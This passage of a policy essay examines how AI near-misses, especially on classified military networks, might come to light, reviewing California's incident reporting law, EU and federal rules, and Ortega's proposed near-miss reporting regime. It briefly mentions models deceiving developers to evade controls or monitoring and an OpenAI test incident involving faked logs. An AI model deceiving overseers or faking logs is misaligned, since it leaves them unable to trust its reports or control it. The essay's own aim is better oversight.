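Congress has forced disclosures about a secret weapons program before. *What America Learned About Democracy When It Gained Stealth* (Collier 2026) describes how the Pentagon developed the B-2 bomber as a special access program, with stricter controls than Top Secret. At first only eight members of Congress knew about the stealth programs. Reporters started investigating the secret budget, and in 1986 the leaders of both parties on the House Armed Services Committee asked for basic figures, some of which Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger released. Congress then ordered further disclosures in the defense authorization act for 1988 and 1989, and the reporting requirements it imposed on special access programs are still law.

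Collier thinks this history shows that Congress can oversee secret technology, including military AI, without giving up necessary secrecy. The precedent is stronger for budgets than for accidents. The B-2 drew attention because it cost $44.7 billion for about 20 aircraft, while an AI near-miss might cost almost nothing. The annual reports on special access programs mainly cover each program's purpose, milestones and cost, so a committee could read one and learn nothing about a failure. The defense secretary can also leave items out of the reports and give them only to the leaders of the four defense committees, again eight people.

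Congress seems more likely to confirm an AI near-miss than to discover one. Its members can still make officials answer questions, as they did over Grand Forks, and the Pentagon's request for $58.5 billion for AI and a related command network in fiscal 2027 gives them a reason to ask. But they first need to know that something happened, and the senators who asked about the Chinese ship cited press reports.

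### Records and retired insiders

Records requests might produce proof faster for AI than they did for nuclear weapons. Records of an AI near-miss that didn't involve nuclear weapons would normally fall under the ordinary classification rules, so they would usually have a declassification date, unlike Restricted Data.

The public can't use FOIA to get a log that only a company holds. California requires developers that redact their published safety documents to keep the unredacted versions, but only for five years, and the rule doesn't cover raw logs. If proof took as long to come out as it did for the nuclear accidents, the best evidence of an AI near-miss might no longer exist.

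The Pentagon also has a backlog of about 140 million pages of paper, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). In October the deputy defense secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered a trial of an AI system for classification decisions, partly because the old procedures delay the release of information. The system could reduce overclassification, but a researcher warned DefenseScoop that it could also make mistakes faster than people do. Some of those mistakes would presumably keep harmless records secret.

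Former insiders may speak sooner than the nuclear engineers did, because people in the AI industry change jobs often. Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, left partly because it was hard to defend against models that break through the systems around them. She discussed this with KQED soon after the Hugging Face attack. People who have handled classified AI systems will still have to keep specific secrets after they leave, but they can warn in general terms that a safeguard is weak.

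### What the reporting laws cover

California's law is a useful test because it deals specifically with dangerous failures of advanced AI. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The law recognizes four kinds of incident:

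- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, or alters or steals them, and a person is injured or dies as a result.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm. The threshold for such a risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes injury or death.
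- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behavior don't count.

Only the rule on deception can cover a near-miss, because the other three require actual harm. In August, Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, told state legislators that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold."

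KQED reported that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but the law excludes deception only in tests meant to provoke it, and OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. A simpler explanation is that nobody was hurt. The faked logs might have qualified under the rule on deception if they showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. In practice the developer makes that judgment first, because the state may not know about the incident.

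The law is even harder to apply to classified work. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes the "lawful activity of the federal government", so the rule on deception probably doesn't cover most military near-misses. The law also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, and a secrecy clause could create such a conflict. The 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, and the developer may never see the logs from a classified network.

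The public won't learn much even from the incidents that companies report. Nobody can obtain them through a records request, and officials may black out trade secrets before passing the reports to lawmakers or the governor, according to CalMatters (2025). From 2027, the state must send lawmakers and the governor an annual summary without names. The largest developers must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using models internally, normally every three months, through the confidential portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

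According to *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a briefing by the campaign group ARI, California has no systematic way to check that companies obey the law. It depends on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. A reporting law might have made those uncertain routes less necessary.

California may tighten its AI rules. OpenAI now wants a tougher version of the state's law, according to The Next Web (*OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*), and on September 18 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi 2026), says the state must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and notes that New York and Illinois have adopted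 similar frameworks. Even with tougher rules, a state would have difficulty obtaining federal secrets.

The European Union's AI Act has an even clearer gap, because it excludes systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. The Act still covers the civilian uses of a commercial model that the military also uses, so the same fault might come to light there. But it defines a serious incident as one that has caused harm, which leaves out most near-misses.

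American federal rules make a similar distinction. The White House's April 2025 memorandum on agencies' use of AI does not cover AI that is part of a national security system. A separate framework for those systems, from October 2024, relied mostly on agencies to oversee themselves.

No comprehensive federal AI law is in force to fill the gap. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals, all of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could have dangerous models evaluated and blocked. One would also put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might find a fault before the military received the model. The regulator would probably have much less say over what happened afterwards on a classified network. The states may not be able to compensate, since *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute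 CSIS, reports that the federal government has actively opposed their attempts to regulate advanced AI.

### A rule that would count near-misses

Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a different test for what companies must report. It works in three steps:

1. Before releasing an advanced model, the company writes a "national security case", a structured argument with evidence that the model doesn't pose certain extreme dangers.
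2. Any event that weakens a claim in that argument is an incident, even if it does no harm. The company must report it to a government agency within 24 hours of discovery.
3. The agency can investigate the cause and order all relevant companies to improve their safeguards.

Ortega draws on civilian industries that already count near-misses. In 2024, for example, an American nuclear plant had to report that its secondary containment had been out of action for eight hours, although there was no sign that the reactor was about to melt down.

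The same test would have changed how officials recorded Goldsboro. If the Air Force had claimed in writing that no single failure after a crash could set off a Mark 39 bomb, the discovery that one switch had been the last barrier would have weakened that claim. Someone would then have had to report it without first deciding how close the bomb had come to exploding. Each time an arming switch was turned by accident could have counted too, although the official definition of an accident did not cover these events.

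Ortega admits that companies could report less by making fewer claims, and suggests that the agency review each case before release. The proposal also does not specify how much evidence weakens a claim, which could become the main dispute after a confusing incident.

As written, the proposal would mostly exclude classified work because it covers publicly released systems, though Ortega notes that companies could also write such cases for models they use only internally. A commercial model inside a military system might be covered if the public can use it too. But the company would have to report, and it may not know what happened, while the military command that does know would have no such duty. To fix this, Congress would have to require the command to report to cleared investigators outside its own chain of command.

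The power to order repairs may matter more than the 24-hour reporting deadline. Known faults in the older nuclear weapons went unfixed for a long time, which suggests that faster reporting doesn't help much unless someone can also require repairs.

### Evidence that could settle the question

The incidents of 2026 favor the "sooner" answer for companies, at least when an outsider notices the damage. For classified systems the evidence is much thinner, and the absence of news can't settle the matter, because a program that has no near-misses looks the same from outside as one that hides them. Several observations would help:

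- **A count by an inspector general.** The senators who wrote about the Chinese ship also asked about undisclosed failures. If investigators published how many serious near-misses had happened in a given year and how many became public within a year, a high share would support the "sooner" answer. A share near zero would support "later or never".
- **California's first annual summary.** If it includes serious incidents that nobody outside the companies had heard of, the openness of 2026 was only partial. An empty summary would mean little, because so few events meet the threshold.
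- **Proof about the Chinese ship.** An official account or documents within a few years would suggest that proof comes out faster for AI than it did for nuclear weapons. If the anonymous sources are still the only evidence in 2040, the nuclear pattern will have repeated itself.
- **An official announcement.** The military could disclose a near-miss on an isolated network before anyone leaked it. Even one such case would be good evidence that classified programs can report on themselves.
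- **Repairs after a secret incident.** Auditors with clearances could check whether other commands and suppliers heard about the fault and fixed it. If they usually did, the case for keeping details secret would be much stronger. The auditors could publish the result without describing the flaw.
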